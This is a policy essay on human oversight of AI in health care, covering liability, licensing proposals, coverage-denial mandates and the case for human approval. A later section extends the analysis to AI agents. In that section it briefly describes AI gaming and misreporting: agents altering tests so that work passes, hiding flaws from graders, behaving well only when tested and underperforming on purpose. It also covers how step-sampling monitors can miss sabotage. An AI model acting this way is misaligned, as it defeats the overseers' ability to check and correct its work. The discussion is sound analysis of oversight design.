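Malpractice law requires reasonable care, not perfection, but a jury judges that care after the injury, when everyone knows whether the software was right. If the doctor followed wrong advice, the patient's lawyer will argue that she should have checked it. If she rejected correct advice, the lawyer will argue that she ignored a tool more accurate than she was, which becomes easier to prove as the software improves.

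If a legislature protected doctors from liability when they followed an approved tool, they would have a reason to sign everything and would catch fewer errors. Protecting only doctors who override the tool would encourage needless overrides. A more neutral rule would protect doctors whether they followed the tool or overrode it, as long as they opened the relevant records and wrote down their reasons. Computer logs could help confirm that they did both.

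Myers and his co-authors want organizations to take on more of the burden. They suggest checklists for judging AI advice, simulation training, and tracking of outcomes, so that doctors learn where a tool tends to fail. These measures would help insurance reviewers too, but an organization has less reason to pay for them while the doctor takes the blame.

### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, proposes licensing the company that provides the AI. It posted version 2.1 of its model bill for state legislatures on September 25, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The main provisions the article describes match those of version 2.0, printed in full in the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026).

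The bill would create a new type of health care provider, a company that delivers clinical services through AI. At the highest level of autonomy, its software could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human on each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances. If a patient reasonably relied on the service, the company would owe that patient the same standard of care as a human provider in the same specialty.

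A company would get its license in three steps:

1. The state's licensing director has 30 days to check that the application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a full ethics review.
2. A successful applicant receives a provisional license, normally for two years. The director may limit where it operates, how many patients it treats and for which conditions, and may require physicians to check a set number of cases first.
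3. The company gets a full license if its performance is at least as good as that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" and it meets the state's other benchmarks. It can apply to finish early.

If the director misses the deadline for a decision, the company automatically receives a provisional license. It only has to swear that it meets the requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This license lasts for up to 90 days or until the director decides.

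A deadline is reasonable, since an agency could otherwise block a product by never answering. But an understaffed agency is most likely to miss the deadline on a complicated application, where an unexamined licence is most dangerous. Nebraska similarly treats insurers' late decisions as approvals, but there the insurer bears the consequences of its own delay, while under the Cicero bill patients bear the risk of the state's delay.

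The limits on provisional licenses also have a large exception. Caps on location and patient numbers do not apply to patients who consent, have a physician's referral or attestation, and either live in an area short of doctors, have a severe condition or are terminally ill. These patients may benefit most from the product, but its errors could also harm them most. A cap on patient numbers does little to contain a faulty product if the sickest patients don't count toward it.

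Tightening the rules later would be difficult. Any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts what AI providers may do needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so four members can block it. The director must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. None of these requirements applies to relaxing a rule. The board has four licensed clinicians, four experts in fields such as AI, ethics and patient safety, and one member of the public. The governor can remove any member at will.

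The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* had the same two-thirds rule, and its 11-member board would have granted and revoked licenses. Cicero's version 2.0 moves those powers to the director, who can suspend a single dangerous company without the board's approval, so the supermajority matters more for hazards that many products share. Utah proposed dropping the heart drug flecainide from AI renewals based only on clinicians' warnings. Under the Cicero bill, a general ban on these renewals would need six votes, and opponents could object that no patient had yet been hurt. A medical board could not impose the ban, because the bill bars other licensing boards from restricting the use of licensed AI services.

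To pay for injuries, each company must carry malpractice insurance suited to its specialty and scale. The bill's example is $1 million per event and $3 million in total. Those limits might suit one doctor, but copies of software repeat the same mistake. If a faulty update injured 30 patients at $500,000 each, the claims would come to $15 million, five times the example's total. The company must also post a bond of at least $50,000 for losses that its insurance does not cover.

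The company must keep a record of each version of its software for two years, so that an auditor can replay a decision. This duty does not cover parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, even though in many products that model might be the part that produced the decision.

Each company with supervised or fully autonomous software must also name a physician as medical director. The director oversees the company's safety procedures, but the title alone does not make her liable for what the AI does. Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, objects that the only physician in the structure is therefore "shielded" from its decisions. This protection seems limited, since a court could presumably still hold the director responsible for her own negligence, such as approving a procedure that omits questions about bleeding. Making her liable for every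 output would leave her to take the blame for decisions she had little control over.

### Authorizing a function

The American Medical Association (AMA) would rather authorize an AI system to do a particular job. On October 13, 2026, it published a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that can carry out a series of steps by itself. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework contains four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence."

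The AMA uses the word "licensure" too, but Nonalgorithmic quotes a footnote that defines it as permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine." Under such a rule, a state might let software renew cholesterol drugs for stable adults, but good results there would not entitle it to renew blood thinners.

The Cicero bill also limits a company to the uses for which it has validated its software, so the two approaches are more similar than their labels suggest. They differ more over who is responsible. The Cicero bill would make the company a health care provider with a direct duty to the patient, while the AMA treats the AI as a system for which several parties are responsible.

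*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives a more detailed account of authorizing a function. It defines five levels of autonomy and assigns one to each combination of task and action, rather than to the whole product. At the middle level, software prepares an order and a person authorizes it in each case. At the next level up, the software acts within limits without that authorization. An insurer's tool could therefore be at the middle level for denials and one level higher for approvals, which is roughly what the coverage mandates require.

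Authorization at the middle level has to be informed, so a signature after 1.2 seconds would presumably not count. Liu and Liu would also require a "safety case" that supports the software's authority with evidence from the place where it operates. If the conditions supporting that authority no longer held, the organization would reduce or suspend it. This approach is more precise than a single license but could produce a lot of paperwork. Liu and Liu want independent researchers to test whether it is workable.

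The AMA followed on October 29 with a more detailed brief on how it would divide liability (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The brief would assign accountability by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm." Developers would answer for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise.

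If an insurer gives a reviewer ten seconds per case, she can't exercise much judgment, so most of the liability should move to the insurer. This is the best available answer to the moral crumple zone, in which people take the blame for failures of a system they barely control. It also gives the insurer a financial reason to allow her more time. But the rule could also excuse a doctor who signed carelessly for years and never complained about her caseload, so courts would have to look at what she knew and whether she could have refused.

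Dividing responsibility can leave the patient facing three defendants who blame one another. A legislature could avoid this by letting the patient collect full damages from any party at fault and leaving the parties to settle their shares afterwards.

### A national license and H.R. 238

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a federal licence for AI in JAMA in April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel agree on how to license AI even though they disagree about how soon it will outperform doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman described how the licence would work for an AI in a rural clinic that had lost its doctors.

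The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor in residency, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for a defined role in that setting. For example, the licence might allow it to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

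The examination is probably the weakest part. Language models began passing such tests in 2023, and exam questions supply the facts that Wachter doubts AI can get from patients. The supervised period would be more informative, but it would have to be much longer than Utah's first phase to rule out rare, fatal errors.

A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, funded by fees from developers, would issue the licenses, and its decisions would bind the states. Bergman would leave states to set rules on supervision, scope of practice and insurance coverage, and cites California's law on AI denials as a good example. Eric Bressman, who argued in 2025 for licensing AI like a clinician, accepts that states may not want to wait for Congress. He urges them to agree on standards rather than let developers set the terms.

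H.R. 238, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, is much narrower. Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. The bill would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state had authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. It would remove much of the legal doubt over pilots like Utah's, but only for products that met the FDA condition. Services in the Cicero license class that does not rely on FDA clearance would not qualify. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

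| Proposal | Who or what gets authority | Evidence required | How authority ends | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero Institute | A company | Performance at least equal to a prudent human provider's | The state's licensing director suspends or revokes the license | The company and its insurer, with a damages cap during the provisional period |
| AMA | A defined function of an AI system | Evidence for that function | The system fails to maintain its performance | Each party, according to its control and knowledge |
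| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | An AI system in a defined role and setting | Examinations, then supervised cases | The license expires or the federal office withdraws it | The institution that uses it bears much of the responsibility |
| H.R. 238 | An AI technology that prescribes | State authorization and FDA review | The state or the FDA withdraws permission | Left to existing law |

None of these proposals is designed for software that refuses insurance coverage. The Cicero bill excludes claims processing, unless the software materially influences clinical decisions about a particular patient. But it would stop insurers from refusing to pay for a necessary service solely because a licensed AI provided it.

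### One harmful renewal under three schemes

A retired man asks an AI service to renew his prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner. He answers "no" when it asks about bleeding, but later mentions that his stools have been dark. The software attributes this to his iron tablets, which can darken stools, and sends the pharmacy a 90-day renewal. No doctor sees the request. A careful doctor would have suspected internal bleeding and ordered a blood test. Ten days later he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and he never fully recovers. His bills and lost income come to $120,000, and a jury values his pain and disability at $600,000.

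Under Utah's current agreement, in the third phase of the pilot, the patient keeps his right to sue the company, but the court would first have to decide what kind of claim he has. If it treats the service like a doctor, he must show that a reasonable doctor would have acted differently. If it treats the software as a product, he must show that the design was defective, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. He might also sue the clinician whose name is on the prescription. The state's promise not to discipline her does not protect her in court. Her position closely resembles Elish's crumple zone, since she is named on a decision she never saw. If he wins, he could recover the full $720,000, subject to any general cap on malpractice awards.

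The Cicero bill makes his case simpler. The company is his provider, so the main question is whether a prudent human would have investigated the dark stools. Doctors routinely answer such questions in malpractice trials, and nobody has to explain how the model works. The company would also have insurance to pay him. But while the license is provisional, a cap on damages for pain and disability protects a company in substantial compliance, unless it was grossly negligent. The bill lets each state set the amount. If the cap were $250,000, he would receive $370,000, a little over half of his losses. He would bear the other $350,000 himself, in effect helping to fund the state's experiment.

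Under the AMA's scheme, the software should not have been renewing blood thinners without evidence that it could do so safely. If it had that evidence, the developer would be liable for the software's mistaken inference about the iron tablets, and the organization running the service would be liable for any decision to renew apixaban without recent blood tests. The named clinician would owe nothing, because she had no chance to exercise judgment. The patient could recover full damages, but if one company built the software and another ran it, he might wait years while they argued over their shares.

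A state could combine parts of both schemes. For example, it could make the company the single responsible provider and require insurance, as Cicero proposes, but drop the damages cap and grant authority one drug class at a time, as the AMA's principle implies.

### Whose income the rules protect

The Cicero Institute's bill says that oversight should protect public health and not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions." Its earlier summary, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, presents the plan as an "Anti-California" strategy that would attract companies and high-tech jobs. On this view, doctors defend human review because it preserves their work, while patients go untreated where doctors are scarce.

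Some evidence supports the charge. In 2023 the AMA issued principles committing it to argue for limits on physicians' liability when they use AI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA also maintains that humans must remain in the loop. Members asked for model legislation declaring that AI will not be used as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician," in a resolution that the AMA (2026) circulated before its annual meeting. That wording makes no exception for software that proves safer, which is hard to reconcile with the AMA's later principle that authority should follow evidence.

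Bihorac makes the opposite charge, that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions "plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies." Cicero is fairly open about this, and its overview promises investors "the certainty they need to deploy capital here."

Both charges are fair, but a rule can serve the people who propose it and still be a good one. Limiting a doctor's liability to decisions she could influence helps doctors and also puts pressure on the people who could have prevented the harm. A deadline for the state helps companies, but also patients waiting for a useful service. The damages cap is harder to defend, because it reduces compensation for people the software injures when the least is known about its safety. A permanent ban on AI prescribing is also harder to defend, because it hurts patients who can't get a doctor.

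## Deciding whether a human should keep the final say when the machine is more accurate

Suppose a state had good evidence that software decides coverage requests or renews prescriptions more accurately alone than when a clinician must approve each answer. Legislators might still want to require that approval, because a human decision-maker can do more than catch errors.

No study has yet shown that AI is more accurate than clinicians in everyday care. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Topol's objection that the case for autonomous AI "remains unproven" because it rests on studies done outside real-world medicine. But anyone writing a permanent law has to consider what the law should do if that evidence arrives.

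### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine jobs that lawmakers might want the person to do. The table lists each job and what an insurer's reviewer would need in order to do it.

| Job | What the reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| Correct errors, biases and rules that don't fit an unusual patient | The skill to spot a wrong recommendation and the power to change it |
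| Take over when the system fails | Recent practice at deciding cases alone |
| Justify the decision | An understanding of the grounds for it |
| Protect the patient's dignity | Time to consider the patient as an individual |
| Answer for the outcome | Enough power, information and time to deserve the blame |
| Stand in as proof that someone has done something | A name on the form |
| Slow the system down | A limit on how fast they can work |
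| Preserve a human job | A salary |
| Help people deal with the system | A telephone and a clear way of speaking |

Crootof and colleagues point out that the different jobs a human overseer might do require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs insight into them but not the power to change them, and someone who is there to absorb blame needs neither.

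A reviewer can therefore do one job well and be useless for another. A specialist who only reads files may catch subtle errors, but the patient can't talk to her. A sympathetic telephone agent can explain a refusal, but if she can't reverse it, she is like the motor vehicle clerk in the article, who can only reply, "that's all the computer will let me do."

Whether a reason for giving humans the final say requires them to sign off on every case often depends on whether the decision is a refusal or an approval. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a woman's cancer drug, and an AI service renews a man's blood thinner prescription. Suppose also that the software is right more often than a doctor in both kinds of case.

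### Someone who answers for the decision

The woman may want a particular person to answer for the refusal. Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern with AI scientists in October 2026, warning that giving AI systems legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity," according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. But patients in the managed-care era complained of "faceless bureaucrats," so having a human decide doesn't guarantee that patients can identify who is responsible.

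In California, the woman's doctor would get the reviewer's name and phone number. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold people responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A reviewer with ten seconds per file lacks at least the time, so blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for an automated system's failure that she had little control over.

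Responsibility would be better placed with the people who chose the software and set her caseload. Arizona already makes an insurer's medical director responsible for all direct denials on medical grounds. A state could hold that director accountable for the software's performance without requiring a signature on each denial. The company that renewed the man's prescription could likewise owe him a doctor's duty of care. Both patients would then have someone to sue and to question under oath, even though no clinician had approved the decision.

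### Reasons the patient can contest

A patient can challenge a refusal more easily if she knows the grounds for it. If the insurer tells her that her record doesn't show she tried a cheaper drug first, she can send proof that she did. At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association resolved to push for disclosure of the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind adverse determinations. An insurer could disclose all three without having a human make the decision.

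A human explanation isn't necessarily more truthful than the software's. Crootof and colleagues warn that a person who doesn't understand why the algorithm reached its result can offer little more than a "post hoc rationalization." Explanations can also mislead the reviewer. In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, Price (2024) describes research by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato on doctors who received information about a model's recommendations. Doctors given a lot of accurate information did better than the model alone, but those given only a little, or a lot that was only somewhat accurate, did worse.

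Patients may also care more about where the evidence comes from than about who weighs it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI's involvement grew. But their views depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. If coverage decisions work the same way, California's rule that software must use the patient's own clinical information may do more to make those decisions seem legitimate than the clinician's signature does.

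Instead of requiring a person to approve every refusal, the law could give patients a right to appeal refusals to a person. Suppose software refuses 1,500 requests a month. Spending ten minutes of a clinician's time on each would take 250 hours. If 30 percent of the patients appealed, the same 250 hours would allow about 33 minutes for each of the 450 cases. The reviewer would also hear from patients and their doctors, who may know facts that the software didn't have.

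But a 30 percent appeal rate is optimistic, since far fewer patients appeal now, and the sickest may be the least able to appeal. A legislature would have to make asking for a human reviewer as easy as replying to a message, and audit the refusals that nobody appeals.

It would also have to define the human review, because an appeal in name only would be no better than having a human nominally approve the decision. European law gives people a right to "obtain human intervention" in an automated decision, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no guidance on judging the quality of that review.

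An appeal doesn't help the man with the blood thinner, because he got what he asked for and has no reason to complain until he starts bleeding.

### Respect for the person

Some people object to a machine deciding anything important about them, however accurate it is. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this objection. In the weaker version, a person makes the process more respectful by doing something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or hearing the patient's side. In the stronger version, human involvement is itself a form of respect, because an automated decision reduces someone to her data.

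An appeal or a conversation could satisfy the weaker version. Of the reasons here, only the stronger version seems to require a person in every case. But it also requires that person to think about the patient, and a reviewer who signs after 1.2 seconds shows her no more respect than an automatic letter would. If the patient never hears from the reviewer, she can't tell whether anyone thought about her case.

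The Pope's speech appears to support the stronger version, since he said that "certain decisions must never be delegated." But his examples were target lists and border databases, and he did not mention insurance. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) connects the remarks to negotiations in Geneva over autonomous weapons. Still, the Pope asked for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions affecting human life, and refusing a cancer drug can be such a decision.

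Oversight can take forms other than a person approving each case. In the Vatican's Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, the Pope also calls for independent supervision and for ways to examine, challenge and remedy decisions. He treats access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care, as a matter of justice. A mandate that kept good software from people without a doctor would be hard to reconcile with that view.

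The person who comforts a patient also doesn't have to make the decision. Prasad suggests that long conversations about the end of life might take up 5 percent of an oncologist's week, and that a nurse or palliative care doctor could have many of them. By the same reasoning, someone who didn't make the decision could telephone the woman about the refusal, listen to her and help her appeal. The man could be allowed to ask for a physician at any point, as Utah's pilot already allows.

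### Choices that accuracy cannot settle

Software can be accurate only against some standard of the right answer. Suppose the woman's drug would probably give her two more months of life, cause severe nausea, and cost $60,000. A good model might predict all three correctly. But she should judge whether the two months are worth the nausea, and whether other members should pay for them is a question about how to spend a shared budget.

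The budget question calls for a general policy. If each reviewer answered it separately, patients with the same disease would get different treatment depending on who handled their file. People should set and publish the coverage criteria and take responsibility for them. Software could then apply the criteria more consistently than a group of doctors.

Bias is also easier to correct through policy than through review of individual cases. A model might correctly predict that patients from poor neighborhoods gain less from rehabilitation because they miss more sessions, but refusing them for that reason could still be unjust. An auditor with 10,000 files would see the pattern, which a reviewer with one file would probably miss.

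No general rule can anticipate every patient's values. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse one, and a doctor who knows this should question the estimate, but an insurer's reviewer learns of it only if someone has written it down. For the same reason, the man's service should ask him how much he minds bruising or fears a stroke, and send him to a doctor if he wants to discuss it. These conversations should happen before the request reaches an insurer.

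### Slowing the system down or stopping it

The slowness of human review can be useful when speed would let an organization harm many people. If a physician spent ten minutes on each claim, at a cost of $25, reviewing the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied in two months would have cost $7.5 million. That expense would discourage an insurer from refusing cheap tests for weak reasons. A state could get the same effect by charging a fee for each denial, and could spend the money on audits or help with appeals.

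Delay protects a patient only if she already has what she needs. When an insurer must wait before ending a nursing home stay, the patient keeps her bed in the meantime. With a new cancer drug, a slow refusal is worse than a fast one, because the woman can't appeal until she receives the refusal. Delaying the man's prescription renewal could leave him without protection against clots. He would be better off getting a 30-day supply instead of a 90-day one and being asked about bleeding before the next refill.

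Reviewers who check individual cases will also have trouble noticing that the whole system is failing. Suppose a faulty update makes the software refuse a drug to all 200 patients who need it. If 20 reviewers share the work, each sees about ten of those refusals among thousands of files. Someone watching the totals would see approvals for that drug fall to zero. A human on the loop, who monitors the system as a whole, should therefore be responsible for stopping it when it fails and have the legal power to switch it off.

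This reason holds even if the software has an excellent record, because that record covers past cases and can't guarantee that tomorrow's update will work. But somebody has to take over when the software stops. An insurer could suspend automatic refusals and approve more requests for a week, but the man would still need his pills. Southwick reports that even Emanuel, who argues for autonomous AI, accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without it during power outages and cyberattacks. To keep their skills, those doctors would have to decide some cases unaided every week, whether or not their decisions were better than the software's.

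### What human approval costs patients

If a human reviewer makes decisions worse, patients are harmed for the sake of whatever other benefits the review provides. Suppose software alone makes a serious error in one prescription renewal in 2,000, and software with a physician's approval makes one in 1,000. Over a million renewals, requiring approval causes 500 additional serious errors. It would be hard to justify this to the patients harmed by saying that the law respected their dignity, especially if letting patients appeal, auditing the software and being able to shut it off could have provided most of the same protection.

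A patient might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk to have a doctor decide. That is an argument for telling patients both error rates and letting them choose. A mandate imposes a doctor's decision on everyone, including patients who would rather have the machine renew their prescriptions at lower risk.

Emanuel also told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Legislators can't ignore that feeling, since patients who distrust the software may avoid care altogether. But the additional deaths from giving a less accurate human the final say are just as bad for the patients and their families.

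Requiring a doctor's approval also limits access. Price argues that medical AI may be most valuable where human experts are hardest to find, and that its designers should not assume a well-trained doctor with plenty of time will be there to check it. The requirement would then withhold the software from the people who need it most. Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class," according to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. If the software is better alone, patients who pay extra for a doctor's approval would get worse decisions.

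Price suggests that doctors may prefer to keep control, whatever the effect on accuracy, because their job security and prestige depend on it. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals often present job protection as error correction. They suggest considering requiring better software instead, which would address a real concern about errors but would not protect jobs. They also object to protecting doctors who "injure more patients through their presence in the loop."

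### What the AMA wants to preserve

The AMA set out its view in August 2026 in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, which lists five lasting responsibilities for physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, guiding the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. Tasks may change, and the objective is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today."

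The AMA wants physicians to help define where human oversight remains essential, to evaluate technology continuously and to intervene when it fails a particular patient. Most of this doesn't require a physician to approve each decision, and physicians could do much of it by setting policy and watching results. Their responsibility for human connection does little to justify requiring a licensed human to decide coverage, because an insurer's reviewer usually has no relationship with the patient.

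The American Medical Association's strongest argument for having physicians approve individual cases is clinical judgment. The AMA expects patients to keep relying on physicians for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. But experiments can test whether doctors are still better at synthesis and discernment than software, and accountability is a legal arrangement that a legislature can change.

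John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that nobody with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He may be right, but a patient might change her mind if the model were more likely to recognize a heart attack and a nurse stayed at her bedside. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes an op-ed about Utah's pilot in which Whyte asked for technology that is "safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight." Utah could meet that standard in the pilot's later phases without a doctor approving every renewal, if it tested the software properly and could stop it quickly.

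### What patients and doctors say they want

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an August 2026 Sermo survey in which 99 percent of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. This is good evidence that doctors would resist autonomous AI, but weak evidence about whether patients would be better off with it. Few doctors have much experience with AI in this role. In an AMA survey from March, only 17 percent of physicians who used AI used it to help with diagnoses.

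Patients' views are less clear. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that people surveyed in June 2026 were unsure whether their own care involved AI. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed, 72 percent thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when it does. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Patients want a say over AI in their care* reports that the share rose to 81 percent when AI is used to make diagnoses, and that most people felt they had too little say. But people can want a say over AI without wanting a doctor to overrule it, and an insurer could satisfy the demand for disclosure with one sentence in a letter.

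Acceptance of AI may be falling as the technology improves. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults by SSRS for Ohio State University's medical center, 42 percent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024. Yet West Health (2026) found that one in four adults had used AI for health information or advice, though most people who had used it recently still preferred a provider for sensitive conversations. One possible explanation is that people prefer AI they control to AI that someone else uses on them, but the surveys didn't test this.

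The published results also don't show what people would choose if human approval meant more errors. Researchers could tell half of a survey's respondents that the doctor and the software are equally accurate, and the other half that the doctor makes twice as many serious mistakes. The difference between the groups' answers would help legislators estimate how much accuracy the public would give up for a human decision.

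### Why legislators guard refusals

Nearly all the coverage laws reserve refusals, rather than approvals, for a licensed human. A refusal puts a company's judgment in place of the patient's and her doctor's, while an approval lets them do what they have already chosen. This suggests that legislators worry about the insurer's power over the patient as well as about errors. If errors were their only concern, they might have reserved whichever decisions do the most harm when software gets them wrong, including approvals of risky operations.

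The rule's history supports this reading. California barred unlicensed people from refusing care on medical grounds before its legislators turned to AI. None of the state coverage laws sets a level of accuracy at which an insurer may drop the clinician. Similarly, the software in Utah's prescription pilot can approve a request but can't give the patient a final refusal, even though a wrong approval is the more dangerous mistake there.

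Saving clinicians' time would also explain why the laws let software approve requests, and legislators may have left out an accuracy threshold because they didn't expect software to reach one. But if the insurer's power is part of the concern, the mandates put the wrong person in charge, since the reviewer usually works for the insurer. An external reviewer whom the insurer can't dismiss would better protect the woman with cancer. That reviewer could use the same software, as long as the insurer hadn't chosen its settings.

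## Applying the model to AI outside health care

Even a reviewer whom the insurer can't fire needs a specific decision to review. A coverage refusal is such a decision, because it takes effect only after a clinician approves it. Much of the work that companies now give to AI has no comparable point for approval. An AI agent may read files, run programs and change data for hours before anyone sees a result.

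### What the health care rule depends on

The coverage mandates rely on six conditions. Health care meets several of them only partly, and general AI agents meet fewer.

| Condition | An insurer refusing coverage | An AI agent on a long task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions with a clear moment of effect | The refusal takes effect when the insurer issues it | Thousands of steps, few of which matter alone |
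| A licensed profession with shared standards | Physicians, who can lose their licenses | Depends on the field, and most programmers need no license |
| A route of appeal | The insurer, then an external review | Usually none |
| Harm confined to one patient | True of a single mistake, but not of a fault in the software | One mistake can reach every customer |
| Outcomes that later show who was right | Sometimes, but rarely for care the patient never received | Quickly for a crash, perhaps never for a hidden flaw |
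| A system that isn't trying to influence its reviewer | Legislators took this for granted | Developers have to test for it |

Some decisions outside medicine meet the conditions about as well as coverage decisions do. When a bank refuses a loan, it decides about one person, can explain its reasons to her and can reconsider if she objects. A legislature could copy the coverage rule almost word for word, but it would have to define a competent reviewer, since loan officers have no medical license and no standard like medical necessity. It might instead require reviewers to regularly pass a test that includes planted errors. Like an insurer, the bank would also have difficulty checking its decisions against outcomes, because it learns which approved borrowers default but never whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

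An agent that writes software fits the model much less well. If it introduces a flaw that exposes customers' addresses, the customers will have had no notice of a decision and no decision to appeal. They can only complain or sue after the harm, which happens to all of them at once.

The last condition matters more as systems become more capable. Developers train many models partly by rewarding work that people or automated graders approve. If the graders miss a flaw, training rewards hiding it as much as avoiding it. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass can repair the program or alter the test, and a reviewer who checks only whether the test passes will accept either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", which covers behavior of this kind.

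Coverage software could develop the same fault. If a vendor tuned its product on how often clinicians accepted its recommendations, the product would get better at writing persuasive denials, whether or not the denials were right. Planted errors would still expose a reviewer who believed them. But testing the software itself becomes harder if it can distinguish tests from ordinary work and behaves well only during tests. Google's report also has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance."

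### One approval against thousands of steps

A clinician can review a coverage refusal in ten minutes, but an AI agent might take 5,000 steps to finish a piece of software that would take an engineer 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could complete tasks of that length, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each step, approval would take almost 42 hours, more than three times as long as writing the software by hand.

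Human review of each step might not catch even the worst mistakes. An agent could open a customer database, copy some records to a temporary file, connect to an outside server and upload the file. Each step is routine in some tasks, and a reviewer who saw them an hour apart, among hundreds of others, could approve all four and let the data leak.

People therefore have to review something larger than a single step. Before the work starts, they can set the goal and the limits, such as which files the agent may change and how much it may spend. During the work, they can require human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, paying money or releasing software to the public. Afterwards, they can examine the finished product. If five of the 5,000 steps cannot be undone, reviewing each of them for ten minutes takes 50 minutes. The coverage rule applies to those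 five steps nearly unchanged, because each takes effect at a clear moment.

Reading a random sample of steps takes even less work, but it is better at finding common faults than rare ones. If three of the 5,000 steps are harmful and a reviewer reads 100, the chance of seeing any of them is about 6 percent. A sample can show that an agent is generally careless, but to find a single act of sabotage, the reviewer would have to choose steps by risk or have software monitor all of them and flag the unusual ones.

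Gaube and colleagues describe this division of labor as three layers. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, developers study results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce the law and contracts. The coverage mandates rely almost entirely on the real-time layer. For a long-running agent, most oversight has to happen in the systemic layer, where someone might notice that the agent has begun to alter tests.

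*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes choosing the form of oversight by risk. Low-risk systems would need only a human on the loop, medium- and high-risk systems would need a human in the loop, and the most sensitive uses would need a "human in command" with ultimate authority over the system's objectives. Sorting by risk is a sensible start, but it leaves out whether the person can do the job. The riskiest tasks may also be the longest and fastest, and a person in the loop would fall behind on them within minutes. Evidence can also change how much oversight a task needs. The paper recommends that a physician review an AI's findings when it screens for diabetic eye disease, but the FDA has let software do this task alone since 2018.

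### Who reads code that AI writes

AI agents do more of their work in software than in any other field. Anthropic analyzed how customers use its models and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, in which an agent runs a program or looks something up. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the other industries as barely getting started.

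The amount of AI-written work that people have to read can grow quickly, as it has for Anthropic's engineers. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Citing a securities filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's earlier figure for the second quarter was eight times. Either output rose more than fivefold in three months or the two figures measure different things. Anthropic also cautions that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

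A reviewer's workload, though, depends on the number of lines. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague read them in half an hour. The colleague would need four hours a day to read eight times as many lines and 22.5 hours to read 45 times as many. At the higher volume, the colleague would have to skip most of the code or hand it to a machine.

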